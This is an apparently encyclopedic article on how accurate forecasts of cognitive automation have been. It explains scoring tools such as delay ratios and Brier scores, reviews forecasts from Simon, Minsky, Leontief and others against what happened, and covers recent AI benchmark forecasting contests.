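# How accurate near-term predictions of sweeping cognitive automation have been

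## What makes a forecast of automation checkable, and how it is scored

Cognitive automation means machines doing work that is mainly mental, such as writing, coding, analysis, diagnosis or clerical processing. Researchers, company heads and consultants have been predicting when it will happen since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Some of the boldest forecasts had a short horizon, defined here as five years or less. It is often hard to tell whether they came true, because forecasters combine several predictions in one sentence, leave the key words undefined and don't say how confident they are.

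### Four links in a sweeping forecast

A forecast that AI will take over a profession and cause mass unemployment is a chain of four claims about capability (what a machine can do, usually on a test), task share (the fraction of the work that machines do in practice), headcount (how many people work in the occupation) and economy-wide employment.

A hypothetical case shows how a forecast can be right about capability and wrong about employment. In January 2021 the head of a software company predicts that within five years AI will do the job of insurance claims handlers, and that mass unemployment will follow. The country has 30 million workers, including 60,000 claims handlers who each settle 500 claims a year, or 30 million in all. By January 2026 the best system decides a test set of old claims as accurately as experienced handlers do, so the forecast was right about capability. But insurers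 let software settle only 30% of claims by itself, because regulators want a human signature on large payouts and half the files are in old databases. If nothing else changed, the other 21 million claims would need 42,000 handlers. However, cheaper processing makes small claims worth filing, and the total rises to 40 million. The 28 million that people still settle are harder, so each handler now settles 480 a year. That takes about 58,300 handlers, a fall of just under 3%. The loss of 1,700 jobs is too small to see in national employment figures. Even if all 60,000 handlers had lost their jobs and found no other work, employment would have fallen by only 0.2%.

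Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. A forecaster who is 70% sure of each claim, given that the one before it holds, should be only 24% sure of all four (0.7⁴). Headcount can also fall for reasons unrelated to automation, such as insurers moving the work abroad, so a forecaster can predict the number correctly but be wrong about the cause.

Some early forecasters distinguished between what machines would be able to do and which jobs they would take, though people who quote them tend to leave this out. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old forecasts to their original sources for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that Simon went straight on to say which jobs people would keep. Simon argued from comparative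 advantage that machines would take the tasks where their edge over people was largest and people would keep those where it was smallest, even if machines could do both. He expected people to keep rough physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service.

### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the stated measure, threshold and deadline by which people will judge a forecast true or false. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, an online forecasting site, tell question writers to define their terms, choose a data source that will still exist at the deadline, provide a fallback source, and work through edge cases in advance. They also borrow a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments: whether a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively if the event happened. "AI will do the job of claims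 handlers" fails this test, but "The national statistics office will count fewer than 30,000 claims handlers for 2025" passes.

Old forecasts vary widely in how easily they can be checked. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* cites a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anyone with the right table can check. It also cites a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear how many services count as many, or whether a machine that does well only on IQ tests has a high IQ. Even a precisely worded forecast may be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but researchers checking it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and older. Forecasts about occupations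 have the same problem whenever a statistics office revises its list of job titles.

Even people who bet money on a forecast can leave its terms too vague to score. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear how the bet should resolve, because its terms didn't define "regularly" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to settle it.

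When a forecast doesn't include criteria for checking it, someone has to supply them afterwards and may be tempted to make the forecast sillier or safer than it was. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, recommend looking for the most reasonable version that observation could prove wrong, without weakening a favoured argument or stretching a disliked one. Of the 257 predictions about AI since the 1950s in their database, they could treat only 95 as timelines for human-level AI.

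### Verdicts and the delay ratio

Six verdicts cover every forecast discussed from here on, all as of December 2026.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| True on time | The event happened by the deadline |
| True later | The event happened, but after the deadline |
| True sooner than forecast | The event came clearly before the year the forecaster gave, or before the forecaster thought it possible |
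| Not true | The deadline has passed and the event has not happened |
| Still open | The deadline lies ahead and the event has not happened |
| Cannot be scored | The wording, or the surviving data, does not settle the question |

A forecast scored "true later" may have missed by six months or by thirty years. The delay ratio distinguishes these cases by dividing the time an event actually took by the time the forecaster gave it. If the event has not happened, the time elapsed so far gives a lower bound, so a five-year forecast made in December 2016 and still unfulfilled in December 2026 has a ratio of at least 2.

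The best-known early case is a forecast about chess. On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a talk to the Operations Research Society of America, written with Allen Newell and published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It made four forecasts with a ten-year deadline, including that a digital computer "will be the world's chess champion" unless the rules barred it from competition (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). At the deadline, the strongest programs were still well below master level, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions' *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, in *Mind over Machine*). According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, this was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion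 in a match under standard tournament controls.

The match ended 39.5 years after the talk. Dividing that by the ten years forecast gives a delay ratio of 3.95, or about 4, and the verdict is "true later." Simon came to the same figure, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*.

Even this seemingly clear forecast is open to dispute. A few months after the match, Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected on an email list that Deep Blue had beaten the champion but had not become champion. IBM had built it to beat Kasparov, and Crocker doubted that it would have survived the preliminary rounds against other players. If the forecast required a computer to hold the world championship, none has, and the verdict depends on whether the escape clause about the rules applies. Most people have counted the match as fulfilling the forecast,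 which seems the reasonable reading of what Simon and Newell meant.

One reason the forecast was out by thirty years is that, by the forecasters' own account, several programs in 1957 knew only the rudiments of chess. A chess expert quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalled reading about the program behind the forecast and laughing. Early researchers also saw chess as a short cut to understanding the mind. According to an account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. The approach that finally won was much narrower, though people disagreed about what it was. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited brute calculation, at 200 million positions a second. Simon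 and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata replied that doubling the machine's speed since the previous year's match had let it look only a fraction of a move further ahead, so most of the improvement must have come from chess knowledge. They added that computers were still far behind people in complex everyday settings.

The forecast was only about capability, and the other links did not follow from the win. Seirawan expected chess players to keep playing and to use the machines as tutors.

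The ratio ignores absolute time. An event forecast for six months that takes eighteen has a ratio of 3 but arrives only a year late, while the chess forecast, with a ratio not much higher, was off by three decades. Recent failed forecasts also look more accurate than those from the 1950s because their ratios are still only lower bounds. A two-year forecast from 2024 that has just failed cannot yet have a ratio much above 1, however late the event turns out to be.

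### The Brier score

When forecasters state probabilities, a finer measure is available. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, devised it for rain forecasts in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its usual modern form it is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given for event $i$, $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and $n$ is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. A 70% forecast that fails scores $0.7^2 = 0.49$; had the event happened it would have scored $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, and total certainty in the wrong thing scores 1.

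Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game, and his has that property. Suppose a forecaster privately believes the chance is $q$ and announces $p$. The expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when $p = q$. Rounding up to certainty or hedging towards the middle does not help.

The 1950 formula adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the modern score. In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. A forecaster who knew only the base rate (how often such events happen) would have said 30% each time and scored 0.21 on the modern scale. Comparing the two scores shows the forecaster's skill. A Brier score means little on its own,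 since, as Open Philanthropy notes, people who forecast sport or weather may score better than people who forecast rare disasters simply because their questions are easier.

Most public claims about automation cannot be given a Brier score because the people who make them give no probability. "AI will replace this job in five years" could reflect near certainty or a hunch. Suppose half of someone's forecasts come true. If they gave each one a 50% chance, their score is 0.25 and they were well calibrated, meaning that the stated odds matched the outcomes. If they gave each one a 90% chance, their score is 0.41, which is worse than if they had always said 50%. Without stated probabilities, nobody can tell which case applies. Words like "likely" hardly help, since people use them for very different odds. Most of the public record can therefore be scored only by the verdict and the delay ratio,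 and Brier scores are confined mainly to surveys, tournaments and prediction markets where organisers ask for a probability.

### Two traps in collections of forecasts

Online lists of failed AI predictions don't show how often such forecasts fail, because they leave out the successes. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* has 44 statements by 30 people, made between 1950 and 2025, whose deadlines had all passed by 28 August 2026. It is fairly careful about its sources and flags rows where the grading is debatable, but it includes only misses. The failure rate would be 88% if those 44 came from 50 forecasts but 9% if they came from 500, and nothing in the list shows which is closer. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) also has no label for successes, only "closed (falsified)" and "open". It marks the chess forecast as closed, the same label it gives forecasts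 that never came true in any form. Enthusiasts do the reverse and list the hits. Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about long-range forecasting, on both sides, rely on selectively chosen examples like these.

Published forecasts are also a skewed sample, because early dates reach print more often than late ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons for this. People tend to state what they think others do not already believe. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more cause to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Record-keeping adds to the bias. When Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, one database recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's.

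A 1972 poll suggests how much a field's most quotable predictions can distort the picture of what it expected. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the poll asked British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that nobody chose five years, one person chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty, and 26 chose more than fifty. Those 63 responses compare with only eleven other recorded predictions from before 1980, according to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*. The popular memory of a field that thought success was near comes largely from its most quotable members. The poll was crude, with five answers to choose from and no question about confidence, but its results are hard to reconcile with that memory.

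In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, surveys give dates something like a decade later than public statements by similar people, though the individual comparisons are noisy, ranging from two years earlier to 23 years later. People who expect fast progress are also more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that researchers on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. Some of that gap could reflect real knowledge. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this case for the heads of AI companies, who have money to raise and so reason to sound optimistic, but who also see the next systems first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Surveys reduce the problem but don't remove it, because answers shift substantially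 with the wording of the question, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The best defence against both traps is a rule for inclusion that ignores how the forecast turned out. A forecast qualifies for scoring here if it has a named person or body behind it, the date it was made, a deadline, and an outcome that an outsider could observe. "AI will transform office work" is excluded, however famous the speaker, because it has no deadline and no observable outcome. The verdict "cannot be scored" is for forecasts that qualified on their wording but whose terms or data proved too loose to judge when the deadline arrived. The rule cannot capture forecasts that nobody wrote down or remembered, so a tally of the verdicts covers well-known forecasts and does not show the failure rate of forecasts in general.

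## Forecasts from 1957 to 2004

The deadlines of the best-known early forecasts passed decades ago, so readers can compare the forecasts with what happened. The table lists forecasts by Herbert Simon; Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory; a commission that the US Congress set up in 1964; the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin; and the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane.

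| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Deadline | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Machines able to fill every human function in organisations | 1960 | 1985 | Not true | At least 2.6 |
| Simon | Machines able to do any work a man can do | 1960, again in 1965 | 1980 or 1985 | Not true | At least 3 |
| National commission | No sharp break in technical progress | 1966 | 1976 | True on time | – |
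| Minsky | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | 1967 | About 1997 | True later, on a generous reading | About 2 |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | A machine with average human general intelligence | 1970 | 1978 | Not true | At least 7 |
| Leontief and Duchin | Clerical workers fall to about 11% of US employment | 1984 | 2000 | Not true | At least 2.6 |
| Levy and Murnane | Driving in traffic and complex communication stay hard for computers | 2004 | None given | True sooner than forecast | – |

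### Simon on machines and managers

In the 1957 talk that contained the chess forecast, Simon also made a much broader claim. Muehlhauser records him saying that machines could already think, learn and create, and that this ability would grow rapidly. The only timeframe he gave was "a visible future", which is too vague to score.

Simon was more specific in a 1960 essay on the corporation of 1985, quoted by Langlois (2002) in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. He wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He also said it would be surprising if computers had not matched the brain's problem-solving within ten years, though he thought eyes, hands and legs would take much longer to replace. He was far too early, but he was right about the order, since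 in 2026 machines are still better at mental work than at most manual work.

Simon's more famous prediction was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, as RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) does, because it appears in his book *The Shape of Automation*, published that year. But he had already written it in 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985. Machines were still far from this in 1983, when Simon told Creative Computing that the program Caduceus was "a pretty good diagnostician in internal medicine" that a doctor might consult about a difficult case. Caduceus worked in only that field and was built from textbooks and doctors' knowledge. Yet Langlois reports that in 1994 Simon still held that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess.

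He never expected these machines to put most people out of work. In the 1960 essay he wrote that the ability to build them "says nothing of how we shall use them". If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, he argued, employers would use the computers for arithmetic. Bookkeepers would then become a smaller share of employees and stenographers a larger one.

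The example proved wrong. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986), a review of US office employment, found that the number of bookkeepers grew substantially between 1950 and 1980, while stenographers became a smaller share of office staff because firms bought dictation equipment. Comparative advantage implies that people will keep some of the work, but a forecaster has to guess the relative speeds of people and machines at each task to say which work.

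His broader forecast for the labour market was more accurate. He expected people to move out of assembly work and routine maintenance and into design, management and personal service. According to Hunt and Hunt, the number of factory operatives fell by 6% between 1972 and 1982, partly because 1982 was a recession year. Over the same period, employment grew by 21% overall, by 25% among service workers, and by 47% among professional and technical workers. The number of managers and administrators grew by 42%, although he had also expected automation to reduce the need for supervision.

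In May 1966 Simon defended his optimism in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He pointed out that unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of rapid technical advance, and argued that this showed "economic institutions, not technology" set the level of employment. He was wrong about capability, since by 1985 nobody had a machine that could do any work a man can do. But he was broadly right about jobs. US employment rose from about 71 million in 1965 to 107 million in 1985, and although unemployment was also higher by then, at about 7%, the country had just been through two recessions.

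In the same letter, Simon made a rarely quoted forecast that average income would reach $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. That is a doubling every twenty years, or growth of about 3.5% a year. After inflation, American family incomes grew far more slowly. This fits with his error about capability, because machines that could do any job would have raised output per person enormously.

### Minsky's two forecasts

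In a 1967 textbook, *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, Minsky predicted that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when computers could beat nearly everyone at chess but could not hold an ordinary conversation. In 2026 AI systems write, program, converse and prove theorems, and it is hard to name a compartment of intellect they have not entered. The forecast has come true late if entering a field is enough, but not if "solved" means that machines are as reliable as people in every field.

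A much bolder forecast appeared in 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. Current AI systems can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but no machine can do those things and also work as a mechanic, so the verdict is "not true". If the forecast had been only about mental work, "true later" would be reasonable, with a delay ratio of six or more.

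This was an unusual view even at the time. In the 1972 poll of computer scientists, only one of 63 respondents expected human-level machines within ten years. Some journalists were also skeptical. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, had described a "colossal job that remains to be done" and pointed out that even the lowest species can live and reproduce without human instruction, which no computer could do.

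### The Triple Revolution and the 1966 commission

Simon and Minsky mainly forecast capability, while others at the time worried more about employment. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about what they called "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. They believed cybernation would give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while needing less and less human labour. Since most people get their income from a job, they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

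As evidence, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963 and unemployment at or above 5.5% so far in the 1960s. It attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's own efforts. The committee wrote that there would be no significant job creation in the private sector "in coming years" if cybernation spread through the service industries as many authorities expected.

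This forecast falls outside the scoring rule because it is conditional and has no deadline, and the committee wrote that no responsible observer would try to describe the exact pace of change. But some of the committee's specific expectations can be checked. It expected productivity to grow faster from then on, but productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973. It also wrote that Black unemployment "cannot be expected to drop substantially". The rate for nonwhite workers fell from 9.8% in 1964 to about 6.4% by 1969, then rose again in the recessions of the 1970s.

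Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964 to study the same worry. Its members included economist Robert Solow, union leader Walter Reuther and IBM head Thomas Watson Jr. In its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission rejected the idea that the country was close to a glut that would make paid work obsolete. The report's best-known line is "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

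The commission separated two questions that the committee had treated as one: which workers lose their jobs, and how many people are unemployed overall. Technology has a large effect on the first, while the second depends on whether demand grows fast enough. If output per worker-hour grows by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while average hours fall by 0.3% to 0.4%, output has to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. From 1953 to 1960 it grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. From 1960 to 1965 it grew by about 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1%, even though productivity was still rising. On this account, the unemployment that the committee had blamed on a technological revolution came from a shortage of demand.

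The commission also doubted that technical progress would break sharply from its past course in the next ten years, partly because new inventions took so long to spread. Its studies suggested that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and perhaps another five to have a large economic effect. Anything that would matter much by 1976 should therefore already have been visible in 1966, and this proved right.

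The commission's employment projections can be tested more strictly because they contain numbers. At its request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment would rise from 70.4 million in 1964 to 88.7 million in 1975. The actual 1975 figure was about 85.8 million, though part of the gap arose because the official count excluded 14- and 15-year-olds from 1967. The projection assumed 3% unemployment, but the actual rate in 1975 was 8.5%. The commission had said that public policy, not technology, would be to blame for any such rise, a claim that is difficult to test and gives a forecaster an excuse for being wrong.

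The projection for office work put clerical workers at 16.5% of employment in 1975, but Hunt and Hunt's figures show they had already reached 17.4% by 1972. According to Riche (1982), a BLS economist, when firms first brought computers into offices, people often predicted that the machines would displace large numbers of clerical workers. Instead, clerical employment rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 19 million in 1980.

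*Automation and Job Loss* (2014), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, judges that "jobs, not work" proved true for the 1960s but that its future is in dispute. Leontief had raised the same doubt in December 1966, when he reviewed the commission's report in The New York Review of Books. He asked readers to imagine a national commission on horses in 1907, which would have noted steady growth in the number of working horses and in the oats each one ate, and projected more of both. The US had about 20 million horses in 1910, and then cars, trucks and tractors replaced most of them, which no amount of government spending could have prevented. He argued that economic theory does not guarantee that demand for labour will recover, so a good past record is weak evidence about a machine that can replace workers entirely.

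### Leontief and Duchin on clerical work

In a 1984 study, Leontief and Duchin projected that clerical workers would fall from about 18% of US employment in 1978 to about 11% in 2000.

They used input-output analysis, the method for which Leontief won his prize. An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry to make one unit of its own product. Building more cars takes more steel, which takes more coal, and so on. If $A$ is the table and $d$ is the list of goods that final buyers want, then the output that every industry has to produce is

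$$x = (I - A)^{-1}d,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying each industry's output by the number of typists, managers or welders it uses per unit gives employment by occupation. To forecast the effect of computers, Leontief and Duchin changed the entries: fewer typists per unit of output, for example, and more purchases of computers. They also let investment respond to changes in output.

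The result depends on what they assumed about each technology. For typists, they assumed that word processors would affect all of the work and save 80% of the time, and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990, which implies a 56% cut in the typing labour needed per unit of output. They assumed that 24% of secretaries typed full-time and the rest typed for a fifth of their time. Typing therefore took up an average of 39% of secretaries' working hours, and the same calculation gives a cut of about 22% in secretarial labour.

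Two years later, Hunt and Hunt thought the study was seriously flawed as a guide to policy. Leontief and Duchin had fixed the growth of demand in advance, although cheaper office work should lower prices and raise sales. They had assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra work, although in practice people ask for more drafts and reports once these become easy to produce. They had also allowed no productivity growth except from computers, so the projected number of farmers and farm workers rose by 46% between 1982 and 1995, after decades of decline. This last assumption inflated total employment and so made the clerical share look smaller. In the scenario that Hunt and Hunt examined, clerical employment fell by only 1.4% over those 13 years, but its share dropped from 16.8% to 12.4% because total employment grew by 34%.

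The official household survey put the clerical share at 13.8% in 2000. However, the survey had counted cashiers as sales workers since 1983, while Leontief and Duchin had counted them as clerical. Adding them back gives about 16%, so the share fell by about two percentage points, not seven. By the early 2020s it had fallen to roughly 12% on the same basis, close to the forecast but more than twenty years late.

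Their critics did not do much better. Hunt and Hunt found it hard to believe that clerical jobs would grow much more slowly than average over the next decade, and the BLS projected that they would grow by 26.5% between 1982 and 1995. Between 1983 and 1995, clerical employment, including cashiers, grew by about 15%, while total employment grew by 24%. Leontief and Duchin were closer on secretaries, whose numbers they expected to fall by 7% by 1995, while the BLS expected a rise of 30%. The number fell by about 14%. Word processors did replace typing, as Leontief and Duchin predicted, but they wrongly extended this to clerical work as a whole, much of which did not involve typing.

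According to the publisher's summary on Schweitzer Online, they concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, subject to some conditions. Unemployment in 2000 was 4%.

### Levy and Murnane on what computers would find hard

Not all early forecasters overestimated what computers could do. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Levy and Murnane argued that computers are good at tasks that people can reduce to rules, and so would leave people two large kinds of office work. These were expert thinking (solving problems with no routine solution) and complex communication (such as explaining, persuading and negotiating). The book predicted that some manual tasks would stay human for the same reason, such as a truck driver's left turn across oncoming traffic. Levy and Murnane wrote that so many things affect the decision that it was "hard to imagine" finding rules to reproduce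 what the driver does.

This was a common view at the time. Two years earlier, Langlois had also counted truck driving among the jobs that suit people, since American roads were designed for human drivers. He argued that building narrow machines and simplifying their surroundings would continue to make economic sense. A race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert in March 2004 seemed to support this view, as no entrant got further than about seven miles along the 142-mile course.

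In 2010 Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person on board ready to take over. In 2020 its sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Levy and Murnane gave no date in 2004, but self-driving cars, which they found hard to imagine, were demonstrated within six years and in commercial use within sixteen, so the verdict is "true sooner than forecast".

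Complex communication took longer. In 2015 the economist David Autor still saw "immense" obstacles to automating flexibility, judgment and common sense (*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*). From late 2022, chatbots based on large language models could explain, argue and advise on almost any subject. In a 2025 study by Google researchers, actors playing patients consulted an AI system and family doctors in writing, and specialist doctors rated the AI higher on most measures. It is less clear how well machines can handle communication that depends on trust or physical presence, so the forecast can be judged more firmly for explaining than for negotiating or managing staff.

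Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down the rules for a left turn or a good explanation, but both forecasts went wrong because engineers got around this by training systems on very large numbers of examples.

Their forecast held up better for jobs. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the US rose from about 1.6 million in 2004 to about 2 million in 2024. Trucks only began regular commercial trips without anyone on board in 2025, between Dallas and Houston.

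## Forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do

Levy and Murnane could only describe in words which tasks would be hard for computers. Since about 2021, forecasters have been able to predict the score that the best AI system will reach by a given date on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Many also give probabilities, which show how surprised they should have been by the result.

Forecasters often underestimated AI in 2022, but since then they have erred in both directions. The 2022 record fits the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, which is milder than the common claim that forecasters always underestimate AI.

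### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes, and forecasters had to assign probabilities to the possible scores instead of giving a single guess.

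Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of free-response maths competition problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Forecasters expected the best scores in June 2022 to be 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported that the actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The errors on the two vision benchmarks were smaller. AI improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower at recognising images that someone had subtly altered to fool it.

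When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected so much progress. The score passed 50% in less than a year, so the verdict is "true sooner than forecast", with a delay ratio of about 0.2.

The size of the 2022 miss was partly luck. Google's Minerva model set the new MATH record on the day of the deadline, and the previous best was about 7%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. The forecasters' real mistake was to treat a jump as almost impossible when they had very little evidence. Only a couple of models had attempted MATH, and both did badly. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

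Hypermind's website also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability on some questions. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 result was already at the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt believed most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, though he had little evidence because they had not registered forecasts.

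In July 2022 Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour working out where improvements might come from, and he then published his own forecasts in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*), so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than him.

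Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH but again far too low on MMLU, even though they had a month longer and Steinhardt had publicly warned them. At the time of his warning, their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, and he estimated that just combining two existing methods would give 74.2%. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, ahead of participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and Hypermind last.

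Two questions are too few to prove skill, but Steinhardt's reasoning held up as well as his numbers. He correctly expected larger models to drive most of the gain on MMLU. On MATH, he identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. One participant in the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

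### The AI Digest survey for 2025

From late 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, helped analyse the 421 responses. The respondents were an unusual group. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

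The survey included five benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the actual gain as a percentage of the gain the median respondent forecast, so 100% means the forecast was exactly right.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain as share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
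| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

The forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021, when the best MATH score rose more than seven times as far as forecasters expected. The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI concluded from the reasons a few dozen respondents gave that some had not extrapolated existing trends, while others had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

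Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench. Many expected the score to climb quickly to its ceiling of around 90%, since AI companies worked hard on this benchmark and advertised their results. Part of the apparent gain had already happened when OpenAI announced a score of about 72% with its o3 model shortly after the survey opened. Measured from that score, the actual gain was only 56% of the forecast gain.

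Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for each, though three questions is a small sample. Most of the error comes from the weapons question. Respondents had doubted that AI could give people with only basic training meaningful help in making such weapons.

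Respondents did worst on revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI figures from August 2024. The true combined figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents extrapolated from the number they were given, they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, while it grew 4.75-fold. In that case, the outdated starting point and the underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the error. With the correct starting point and the same growth rate, they would have predicted about $22 billion, which is still much too low.

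However, respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence about which group is right about the long run, partly because the groups disagree about what the scores mean. Someone can expect AI to do very well on tests and still think that replacing workers will take decades.

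### How the authors of *AI 2027* grade themselves

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and far exceeds human ability by the end of that year. They included many numbers so they could check its accuracy later.

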